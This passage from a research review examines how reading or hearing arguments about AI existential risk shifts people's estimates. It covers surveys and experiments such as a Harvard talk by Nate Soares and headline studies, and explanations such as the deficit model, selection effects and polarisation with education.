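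Even humanity's survival to 2100 might not settle the disagreement, because superforecasters gave it a 99.62% chance and experts 97%, a ratio of only 1.03. Questions with nearer dates could be more informative. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

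## Experiments that expose people to information about AI risk

A survey cannot show whether arguments about AI risk made people worried or whether worried people sought out the arguments. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who reads the arguments. Suppose researchers toss a coin for each of 1,000 volunteers and give an article about AI risk to those who get heads, while the rest serve as the control group. The two groups will be similar on average in age, politics, earlier worry and even traits that nobody measured. If their opinions then differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the article.

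In a before-and-after study without a control group, researchers ask everyone a question, show everyone the same material and ask again. This design is stronger than a survey but weaker than an experiment. Age and temperament cannot explain a change within the same person, but people may have forgotten their first answer, thought a little more, or guessed what the researchers hope to see. Suppose people who read about AI risk raise their estimate of extinction from 20% to 26%, while people who read about gardening raise theirs from 20% to 22% just from being asked twice. The effect of reading about AI risk is then 4 points, but without the gardening group the researchers would report 6.

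### A talk at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation with him, and the audience asked questions for 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

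About 180 people attended and 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies develop it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of them (54) did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

The second survey also asked how much people had heard or read about the risk arguments before that day. This question measures engagement with the arguments, not use of AI or technical training. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about them.

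| Earlier engagement | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the talk, how much people had engaged with the arguments did not significantly predict their estimates. Afterwards, those who had engaged less tended to give higher estimates (a correlation of −0.25). Newcomers' larger increase was therefore not simply the result of lower starting estimates.

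The fall among self-described experts comes from two people. If each had been equally likely to move up or down, both would have moved down a quarter of the time. The evidence for a rise among newcomers is stronger, because nine people moved and all moved up, which would happen by chance about once in 512 times.

The audience's average confidence in its answers also rose, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, with the largest increase (0.8) among people who had heard only a little about the topic. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. An hour of discussion thus left newcomers both more worried and more confident in their opinions. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people really updated their beliefs, but a persuasive speaker might produce the same pattern even with bad arguments.

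The size of the changes is uncertain because people chose from seven wide bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the middle of its band. A move from 59% to 61% would count as a 20-point rise, while a move from 41% to 59% would count as no change. Nine of the 15 newcomers accounted for the group's average rise of 12 points, or about 20 points each, the equivalent of one band.

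Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the arguments. People who had just spent an hour listening to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him, though their answers were anonymous. The two people who wrote the survey were both on stage, and one of them had written the book under discussion, so they had an interest in the result. The audience was self-selected, and only half answered both surveys. People who found the talk unconvincing may have left without answering the second one.

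Another weakness is that people answered the question about their earlier engagement after the talk. Someone who had just heard several surprising arguments might well decide that they had known only "a little" before. That would put the people whose views moved most in the newcomer group, which could create part of the pattern. Asking the question before the talk would have prevented this.

### News items and short arguments

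In earlier studies with the same design, estimates also rose. In the Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* (2023), 500 American and Dutch adults each read or watched one news item about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. In April 2023 the group tested seven more items on 350 Americans, 50 per item. Average estimates rose after every item, by about 4 to 11 percentage points. The largest rise followed a *Time* article by Yudkowsky that called for shutting down AI development.

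The Observatory also reported that "awareness" rose in 40% of participants in the first study, meaning that they ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction or named it for the first time. This measure counts a fall as no change. Some people's answers change in both directions when researchers ask twice, so counting only the rises will show an effect even when there is none.

In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), an AI Impacts poll by Katja Grace and Nathan Young, Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments and answered again. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. With 500 people, that is roughly 100 rises and 75 falls, and a gap that large would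 appear by chance about 6% of the time.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only claimed that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was third worst at raising participants' estimates of the risk, but they rated it the third most compelling. Grace and Young acknowledge that this counts against the idea that the public can tell arguments from noise. The result is also a reason to doubt small rises found by studies that had no dummy.

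An earlier round of the same poll showed counterarguments under each argument. In that round, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. The argument from expert opinion did worst, perhaps because readers learned from it that experts put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5%. The median participant had started at 11%, so people may have lowered their estimates to be closer to the experts' figure. Information about a risk can therefore reassure people who had imagined something worse. Grace and Young call the poll "small and scrappy", and the ranking of the arguments is unreliable because there were about 45 people for each one.

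A more careful study found that alarming texts lowered opinions of AI without clearly increasing fear of losing control over it. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 815 Americans to read one of five packets. Four explained AI systems neutrally, with or without language that made the systems sound human, and this language made little difference. The fifth, which 97 people read, contained extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms.

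After the alarming packet, people thought worse of AI's impact on society and trusted safety testing less. Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are if views changed with how probable they are if views did not. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 to 1 in favour of a change for social impact and 37 to 1 for safety testing. The result for loss of human control was inconclusive, and there was moderate evidence that views on whether AI will replace human workers did not change.

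The finding on safety testing is weaker than the Bayes factor suggests, because people answered different questions on that topic before and after reading. If the second set was harder to answer optimistically, confidence would have fallen anyway. The 718 people who read neutral packets answered the same two sets, so comparing them with the 97 who read the alarming packet would show whether that packet itself lowered confidence. Hou and colleagues instead judged its effect only by the change among its own readers.

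### Randomised articles and headlines

Experiments with a control group confirm that reading about AI's dangers makes people more negative about it, at least for a few minutes. The 1,330 Americans in Palm and colleagues' survey of chatbot use appear to have been the control group of a larger experiment in May 2024. They read only a one-sentence definition of AI. Another 829 people also read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits for health, jobs, safety and education, and 877 read a matching article on its risks in those areas.

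The risk article had about twice the effect of the benefit article. On a seven-point scale, it made people's expectations of AI's impact 0.80 points more negative, while the benefit article made them 0.40 points more positive. The risk article also lowered people's rating of AI's benefits relative to its risks by 0.67 points, about the same as the 0.65-point gap between chatbot users and non-users on that question in the same survey. This effect came from a few minutes of reading and may not have lasted.

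The risk article increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the benefit article did not reduce it. This fits the finding that experts who see great benefits in AI want about as much regulation as the public does.

Palm and colleagues removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on either article, but the control group had no article to skip. This weakens the comparison slightly, because the people who remained in the article groups may have been more patient or more interested than the control group. The articles were also about everyday harms such as surveillance and faulty decisions, so the results provide little evidence about fear of extinction.

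*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 people in total, that tested stories about AI causing human extinction. Critics often argue that such stories draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi showed people five headlines, each with a short introduction, about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Most participants were American, and half of those in the second experiment were British.

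The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms:

- In the first experiment, people who saw the catastrophe headlines also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points.
- In the second, they thought the impact of present harms would be 0.42 points smaller on a ten-point scale. This is the best evidence for distraction, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests.
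- In the third and largest, with 4,800 people, the same measure rose by 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

In every group, people thought present harms more likely than catastrophe.

These results are evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about biased algorithms. They are less informative about public debate as a whole, because participants rated each risk separately and could worry about both, while newspapers have limited space and governments have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, similarly concludes that the experiments leave open whether extinction stories affect funding and regulators' attention.

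In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) ran an experiment in March and April 2024 with a probability sample of 1,491 US adults, which is rare in this kind of research. Participants were randomly assigned to read three short passages about either AI or other science, on language, medicine and dating. They then rated how much they trusted each advance.

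People who read about AI were less trusting in all three areas, by 0.75 standard deviations for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for dating. Nikolova and Angrisani suggest that the gap was smallest for medicine because people may be hopeful about better diagnosis and life-saving treatment. Even in medicine, people found the AI advance less exciting than the other advance, and this statistically accounted for about half of the gap in trust.

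This experiment shows that people trust some AI products less than some scientific findings. It doesn't show that learning about AI reduces trust. The dating passages, for example, compared chatbot companions with research on the brain chemistry of love. Many people would trust a chatbot companion less than a finding about dopamine, regardless of how much they had read about AI. To measure the effect of learning, Nikolova and Angrisani would have needed a group that rated the same AI products without reading about them.

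### Messages that people find compelling

People may accept that a risk exists without wanting to do anything about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, and so saw each message about three times.

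Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. They ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children. That may be good advice for collecting signatures, but the test did not measure whether any message changed anyone's opinion. Forced choices also give only a ranking, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had moved people strongly. The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI policy, so they had a practical reason to look for the most effective message and no obvious reason to make extinction look unpersuasive.

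Stories about harm to people can also raise concern. According to *if trying to communicate about ai risks make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia became more concerned about AI risks after reading any one of several such stories. The researchers compared concern before and after reading, so some of the rise could come from asking people about their concern twice.

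### How long the effects last

Almost all of these results reflect what participants thought within minutes of reading or listening. The Existential Risk Observatory did not measure how long its effects lasted, but suggested, based on research on other subjects, that about half of such effects tend to persist. Its follow-up called for studies that track people over time, as did Nikolova and Angrisani.

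The nearest evidence on how long such effects last comes from experiments on persuasion about other topics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes studies in which an AI system or a human tried to change people's minds in a text conversation. In September 2026, 2,782 of the participants rated their attitudes again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect was much smaller but still detectable, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate study, in which professional fundraisers and an AI system asked people to give to charity, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

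A conversation that answers a person's own objections is probably more memorable than five headlines. If even its effect mostly fades within a year, the effect of a single article about AI risk may fade at least as much. But people who become worried about AI may start to notice news about it, which could sustain their worry. People now come across news about AI more often than they come across reminders of most topics.

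### Newcomers and people versed in the topic

One reason to expect newcomers to move more is that they have taken in less information. Suppose a person's estimate of a risk is the average of everything they have taken in about it. After *n* pieces of information, one more will move the estimate by (new − old) / (*n* + 1). If two people both put the risk at 50% and hear a talk that points to 90%, someone who had taken in three pieces before will move by 40 / 4, or 10 points, while someone who had taken in 39 will move by 40 / 40, or 1 point. Real people do not weigh all evidence equally, but the example shows that experienced people can be open-minded and still barely move.

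The Harvard survey fits this pattern, and so do two randomised experiments on other subjects. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives in a future where something has gone wrong. In the scenario for one experiment, with 1,007 people, cuts to science funding had delayed a medical appointment by 14 months. In the scenario for the other, with 894 people, a cyberattack had knocked out satellites. Control groups either read an expert's story on the same topic or used the system to write about something unrelated.

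In the science funding experiment, writing the story increased support for funding among people who knew little about the issue, by 0.32 standard deviations compared with reading the expert's story. Among people who knew more, the effect was close to zero. In the satellite experiment, the effects were also larger among people less familiar with the issue, but the difference was statistically significant only when the comparison was with unrelated writing. Ashkinaze and colleagues had predicted this pattern before collecting the data, which makes it less likely to be due to chance.

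Nikolova and Angrisani found no such pattern. Their participants rated their awareness of AI or science before reading, and the effect on trust did not depend on these ratings. This may be because the experiment tested reactions to particular products, such as a chatbot companion, that even well-informed people may not have considered. Only 23 of the 1,491 participants claimed expert awareness, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about experts.

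In most of the evidence, people who were already well informed changed their views only slightly. Field's short readings barely changed the views of AI specialists, and four months of debate barely changed those of the forecasters in the 2022 tournament. But none of these studies gave the same material to randomly chosen newcomers and experts, with control groups of each, which would be the cleanest test of whether newcomers change their views more.

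### Exposure over years

In the Harvard survey, people who had heard a great deal about the arguments arrived with estimates similar to those of people who had heard only a little. If earlier exposure had raised their estimates, and the rise had lasted, they should have arrived with higher ones. So although a single event can raise newcomers' estimates by 12 points, there is reason to doubt that years of hearing the same arguments would raise them much further.

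Several things could explain this. Earlier increases in worry may have faded, or people who kept reading may have met good counterarguments. The makeup of the audience may also hide the effect, because someone who has barely heard of AI risk but spends an evening at a talk on extinction is probably more worried than most newcomers. With only 89 people, the margin of error on a correlation is about 0.21, so the survey could have missed a weak link between engagement and worry.

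Exposure may also build up across a population. In the Existential Risk Observatory's American surveys, respondents were asked, before seeing any news item, to name three events that could cause human extinction in the next century. The share who named AI rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023. The group's follow-up suggests that news coverage of ChatGPT may explain the rise. However, each survey reached different people, and respondents could name AI as a possible cause of extinction without thinking extinction likely.

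Randomised trials of repeated exposure last only weeks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared a single session of chatbot use with four weeks of daily use. It measured outcomes such as loneliness and depression, not views on AI risk.

In a trial lasting years, researchers could give one group a monthly reading list on AI risk, but unlike in a trial lasting minutes, they could not stop the control group from reading about the subject in the news. If everyone saw 200 articles a year anyway and the reading list added ten, the trial would measure only the effect of the extra ten. A more practical design would be to allocate places on a popular course about AI risk by lottery and survey both the winners and the losers a few years later. This would measure the lasting effect of intensive exposure to the arguments, including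 on people who had expected the course to convince them of the opposite.

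## Why familiarity and concern go together or part ways

Chatbot users worry a little less about AI than non-users, but AI researchers who have thought a lot about risk worry a little more than those who have not. People new to the arguments change their minds more than people who already know them. Five explanations could account for such patterns: people change their views as they learn, worried people seek out the topic, people who work on AI have a stake in it or chose the field because they were already hopeful about it, people adopt the views of those around them, and knowing more makes people hold their existing values more firmly. Several may be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

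### Learning and the deficit model

The simplest explanation is that people change their minds because they learn new information. If so, people who start far apart should move closer together as they learn the same facts. Lasting disagreement among people who know the same arguments counts against this explanation. For example, the leaders at the Summit on Existential Security had read most of the same arguments but still gave very different estimates of the risk.

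There is better evidence that people learn from using AI. In a British experiment, people who used ChatGPT became more positive about AI on several issues and did not come to see their own jobs as more at risk. News coverage may teach people less. *The next media fueled moral technology panic* combines repeated surveys of a Dutch sample during the rise of ChatGPT with an analysis of Dutch news. People quickly became aware of ChatGPT, but exposure to news about it did not influence how they saw its impact on society.

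Scientists and governments have often relied on the deficit model, a one-sided version of the learning explanation. Under this model, the public resists technology out of ignorance, superstition and fear (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008, *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*). It implies that people who understood the science would mostly agree with the experts. Many AI researchers seem to hold a similar view, since more than half of those Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 blamed worry about AI largely on misunderstanding.

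If the deficit model is right, people who know more science should be clearly more favourable to it. Allum and colleagues tested this with 193 national surveys from 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. The surveys included short quizzes that asked, for example, whether lasers work by focusing sound waves. After controls for age, sex and education, people whose knowledge was one standard deviation higher had attitudes 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. That would be 1.6 points on a 100-point attitude scale with a standard deviation of 20.

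The link between knowledge and attitudes was stronger for science in general (0.14) than for particular technologies. General scientific knowledge had almost no link with attitudes to genetically modified food (0.03) and a slightly negative one with attitudes to environmental science (−0.03). Knowledge of biology predicted attitudes to genetically modified food a little better, at about 0.07. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024), a later study of 144 countries, found a positive link between knowledge and attitudes to science in all but one. The deficit model therefore contains some truth, but differences in knowledge explain very little of the variation in people's attitudes.

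Research on nuclear power suggests one reason why familiarity sometimes goes with concern and sometimes doesn't. In the 1970s, psychologists asked lay people and experts to judge the risks of 30 activities and technologies. Lay people saw the risks of nuclear power as involuntary, uncontrollable, unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic. They found X-rays, which also involve radiation, much less frightening and less risky. Lay people's risk ratings closely followed how much they dreaded a hazard, how likely an accident was to be fatal and how many deaths they expected in ordinary and disastrous years. The experts' ratings were unrelated to dread or any of the other eight qualities the researchers measured.

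Lay people and experts were therefore partly judging different things. Someone may know that reactor accidents are rare and still dread one because nobody nearby could escape it. Some of the disagreement about AI may have the same source. The German public rated self-driving cars much riskier than AI experts did, perhaps partly because people worry about being unable to brake as well as about how often the cars crash.

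Attitudes to genetically modified food are the strongest evidence for the deficit model. In a 2017 survey of 501 US adults, people who opposed it more strongly scored lower on a science quiz but rated their own understanding of it higher. The correlation between opposition and quiz scores was only about −0.2, so quiz scores accounted for little of the variation in opposition. The study found the same pattern for gene therapy, but no significant pattern for climate change.

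Fear of AI is only partly linked to a lack of knowledge. People who score badly on tests of AI knowledge are slightly more afraid of it, and people who claim to know a lot are not noticeably more worried than others. Some of the most worried people are safety researchers who have spent years on the subject.

### Worried people who seek out the topic

Worry can also lead people to read about AI risk. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 researchers are worried about AI. Their worry makes them more likely to read a lot about AI risk, so 60% of them do, compared with 20% of the others.

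| | Read a lot | Read little | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worried | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Not worried | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |
| Share worried | 56% | 18% | 30% |

Heavy readers are three times as likely to be worried as light readers, although reading has not changed anyone's mind. This is a selection effect, and researchers cannot distinguish it from persuasion with a single survey.

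The real differences among AI researchers are much smaller, so a weaker selection effect could explain them. If an apparent error in the tables by Grace and colleagues is corrected, 41% of researchers who had thought a lot about the subject put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 10% or more, compared with 38% of all the researchers surveyed. Selection alone would produce this gap if 44% of the researchers who gave that answer had thought a lot about the subject, compared with 39% of the rest.

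Researchers found a probable selection effect in opinions on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Kahan, Braman and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 US adults in December 2006 for *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008). Of the 18% who had heard "some" or "a lot" about nanotechnology, 81% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the others. (One sentence in the paper reverses the first result, but the table is clear.) Earlier polls had found similar results, and some researchers had predicted from them that the public would become more favourable as it learned more.

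People who knew about nanotechnology were less worried about it, but they were also less worried about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and the internet. Learning about nanotechnology is unlikely to make anyone less worried about mad cow disease. Kahan and colleagues concluded that some other trait probably made people both less worried about risks and more inclined to learn about a new technology. Men, white people, the more educated and people with individualistic values were the most likely to have heard of nanotechnology.

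Pollsters could apply the same test to AI by asking chatbot users and non-users about hazards unrelated to computers, such as food poisoning. If users worried less about those hazards too, their lower worry about AI would probably reflect temperament more than experience with chatbots.

Selection cannot be the whole explanation, because people randomly assigned to read about AI's dangers became more negative about AI, at least for a few minutes.

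### Following the same people over time

Surveying the same people repeatedly could help separate selection from persuasion. Suppose researchers survey the 1,000 people in the example before any of them have read about AI risk, and again a year later. The table shows the shares who would be worried if selection were the only cause and if persuasion were the only cause.

| | Later heavy readers, before | After | Light readers, before | After |
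| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection only | 56% | 56% | 18% | 18% |
| Persuasion only | 18% | 56% | 18% | 18% |

The second survey gives identical results in both cases. Only the first survey shows whether the heavy readers were already worried.

Even with surveys a year apart, an alarming news story could still cause both the worry and the reading, and the surveys cannot show which came first within that year. More frequent surveys would help. Renjing Zhang (2026), in *From "usefulness" to "dependence"*, surveyed 524 Chinese university students every six months from June 2024 to December 2025, measuring their use of generative AI and their concerns about it. Such data can show whether a student's concerns change before or after their use does.

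People who drop out can also distort the results. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026), a study of AI in museums, describes yearly interviews with a panel that shrank from 23 people in 2023 to 19 in 2026. Both of its collection researchers left, including one of the strongest critics of AI. The panel's resistance to AI seemed to soften, but some of that may be because critics left. The interviews may also have made participants pay more attention to AI, or encouraged them to tell a neat story about how their views had developed.

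### Hopes and careers

Experts may be more optimistic than the public because their income depends on AI. If so, people's views should change when they take or leave a job in the field, and people in industry should be less worried than academics. The evidence is mixed. People in industry and academics gave the same median estimate of the risk in the survey by Grace and colleagues, but Pew's business experts had more confidence in AI companies than its academics did.

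Self-interest could make engineers less worried about AI, but it could also influence people who warn about the risk. Safety researchers, for example, might be more worried because their jobs depend on other people taking the risk seriously.

Alternatively, experts may have been hopeful about AI before they entered the field. This alone would explain the gap in optimism between Pew's experts (56%) and the public (17%) if people who expected good effects were about six times as likely as everyone else to become AI experts, since (56/44) ÷ (17/83) ≈ 6.2. That is quite plausible, as few people spend years training for work they expect to do harm.

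A study that surveyed students before they chose a degree, and again after several years of work, could test both explanations. If self-interest matters, students who go into AI should become more optimistic after they start earning money from it. If selection matters, they should already be more optimistic than their classmates in the first survey.

### The views of friends and colleagues

People may also adopt the opinions of those around them. Few people have time to assess every argument about AI themselves, and disagreeing with friends and colleagues is uncomfortable. If this explanation is right, opinions should depend more on employer, city and friends than on knowledge, and should change when people move to a new group.

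Some evidence fits the idea that people's communities influence how worried they are about AI. AI researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave higher estimates of the chance of extinction than those who took it in Europe or North America. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts were more worried than the superforecasters and far more likely to have attended an effective altruism meetup, though people who were already worried may have been more likely to go.

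The wide disagreement within groups, such as the safety leaders at the summit or the members of each profession on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, is evidence against this explanation. People may still follow a smaller circle, such as a few close colleagues, but surveys do not usually record these circles.

A university could test whether colleagues' views on AI risk affect a person's own by assigning new doctoral students to offices at random. If students who shared an office with worried colleagues became more worried than the others, the students' choice of colleagues could not explain the difference. The test would not show whether they had heard good arguments or had just wanted to fit in.

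### Knowledge that hardens existing values

Information may push people further in the direction they already leaned, which would widen the spread of opinion without necessarily moving the average. If people's opinions converged as they became better informed, that would count against this explanation.

Kahan and colleagues tested whether balanced information changes people's views of nanotechnology. One group of 1,500 people read only a short definition. Another group of about 350 read two balanced paragraphs, one on benefits such as better treatment of disease and one on risks such as harm from inhaled particles. On a scale from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks), the average was 2.66 without the paragraphs and 2.65 with them.

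Although the average was stable, two groups of readers moved in opposite directions. The average was 0.16 points higher among readers who favoured both individual freedom and social hierarchy, and 0.16 points lower among those who favoured equality and collective responsibility. Without the paragraphs, the two groups did not differ significantly. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), the journal version, reports no support for the "familiarity hypothesis" that approval grows with awareness.

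The effect was small, and Kahan and colleagues used one-sided significance tests, which make it easier to reach significance. They also compared many groups, which increases the chance of a false positive. The experiment is therefore better evidence that balanced information did not win people over than that it divided them.

National survey data suggest that education widens some disagreements but not others. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, analysed the 2006 and 2010 General Social Survey, a large survey of US adults. Liberals and conservatives with more science education disagreed more about stem cell research, the Big Bang, evolution and climate change.

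Drummond and Fischhoff found a larger political divide over evolution among people with more science education. They measured political views on a seven-point scale. With each step towards the conservative end, the odds of accepting evolution were multiplied by an extra factor of 0.76 among people who had studied science at both high school and college, compared with those who had not. Over all six steps this comes to 0.76⁶, or about 0.2, so the ratio between the odds for extreme liberals and extreme conservatives was about five times as large among people with more science education. The climate result is less certain because that analysis included only 141 people.

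Political differences over nanotechnology and genetically modified food did not grow with education. Knowing more about nanotechnology also made no difference to political disagreement about it, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on the experiment by Kahan and colleagues. Other research on knowledge and polarisation has focused on climate change, evolution and vaccines, so it may exaggerate how often knowledge divides people.

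Drummond and Fischhoff suggest several reasons why education might widen disagreement:

- Educated people may be better at finding arguments for what they already believe.
- Their confidence may grow faster than their knowledge.
- They may be more likely to know which side their political or religious group has taken.

Disagreement about genetically modified food did not grow with education, possibly because neither party had adopted the issue as its own. Drummond and Fischhoff leave open whether education causes polarisation.

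Knowledge could also strengthen opinions without dividing people along party lines. Allum and colleagues cite British research from 1992, which found that people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology often felt either very positive or very negative about it. YouGov's 2023 poll found a similar pattern among people who said they understood AI. However, AI researchers were no more confident than the public in their forecasts about machine consciousness.

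### How AI differs from earlier technologies

The deficit model works best when experts agree. In a Pew poll, 88% of scientists and 37% of the public thought genetically modified food was safe, so a person who thought it dangerous disagreed with the large majority of scientists. But AI researchers disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

Some of the people who build AI also warn about it, as the calls from major AI companies for a slowdown in 2026 show. Learning more about what AI developers think may therefore make a person more worried. These warnings are hard to explain by self-interest, although a sceptic might reply that a company can benefit from making its products sound powerful, or from rules that hold back its competitors.

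Unlike nuclear power, ordinary people can try AI for themselves, and about half of US adults use chatbots. Concern about AI in Pew Research Center polls was much higher in 2026 than in 2021, even though use had spread. This suggests that unfamiliarity is not the main reason people worry about AI. Using a chatbot may make that chatbot familiar without making people feel they have any control over what companies build next.

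AI changes much faster than most earlier technologies. What a person learned about nuclear reactors in 1975 was still mostly true in 1980, but someone who last tried a chatbot in 2023 may badly underestimate what AI can do in 2026. Two people who have spent the same amount of time learning about AI may disagree simply because they learned about it in different years. Surveys that measure how much people have heard or read about AI, but not when, would miss this.

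Opinion on AI may come to resemble opinion on climate change, since Democrats now seem more worried about AI than Republicans. If the parties take opposing positions on AI, Drummond and Fischhoff's findings suggest that the gap will be widest among the most educated voters.
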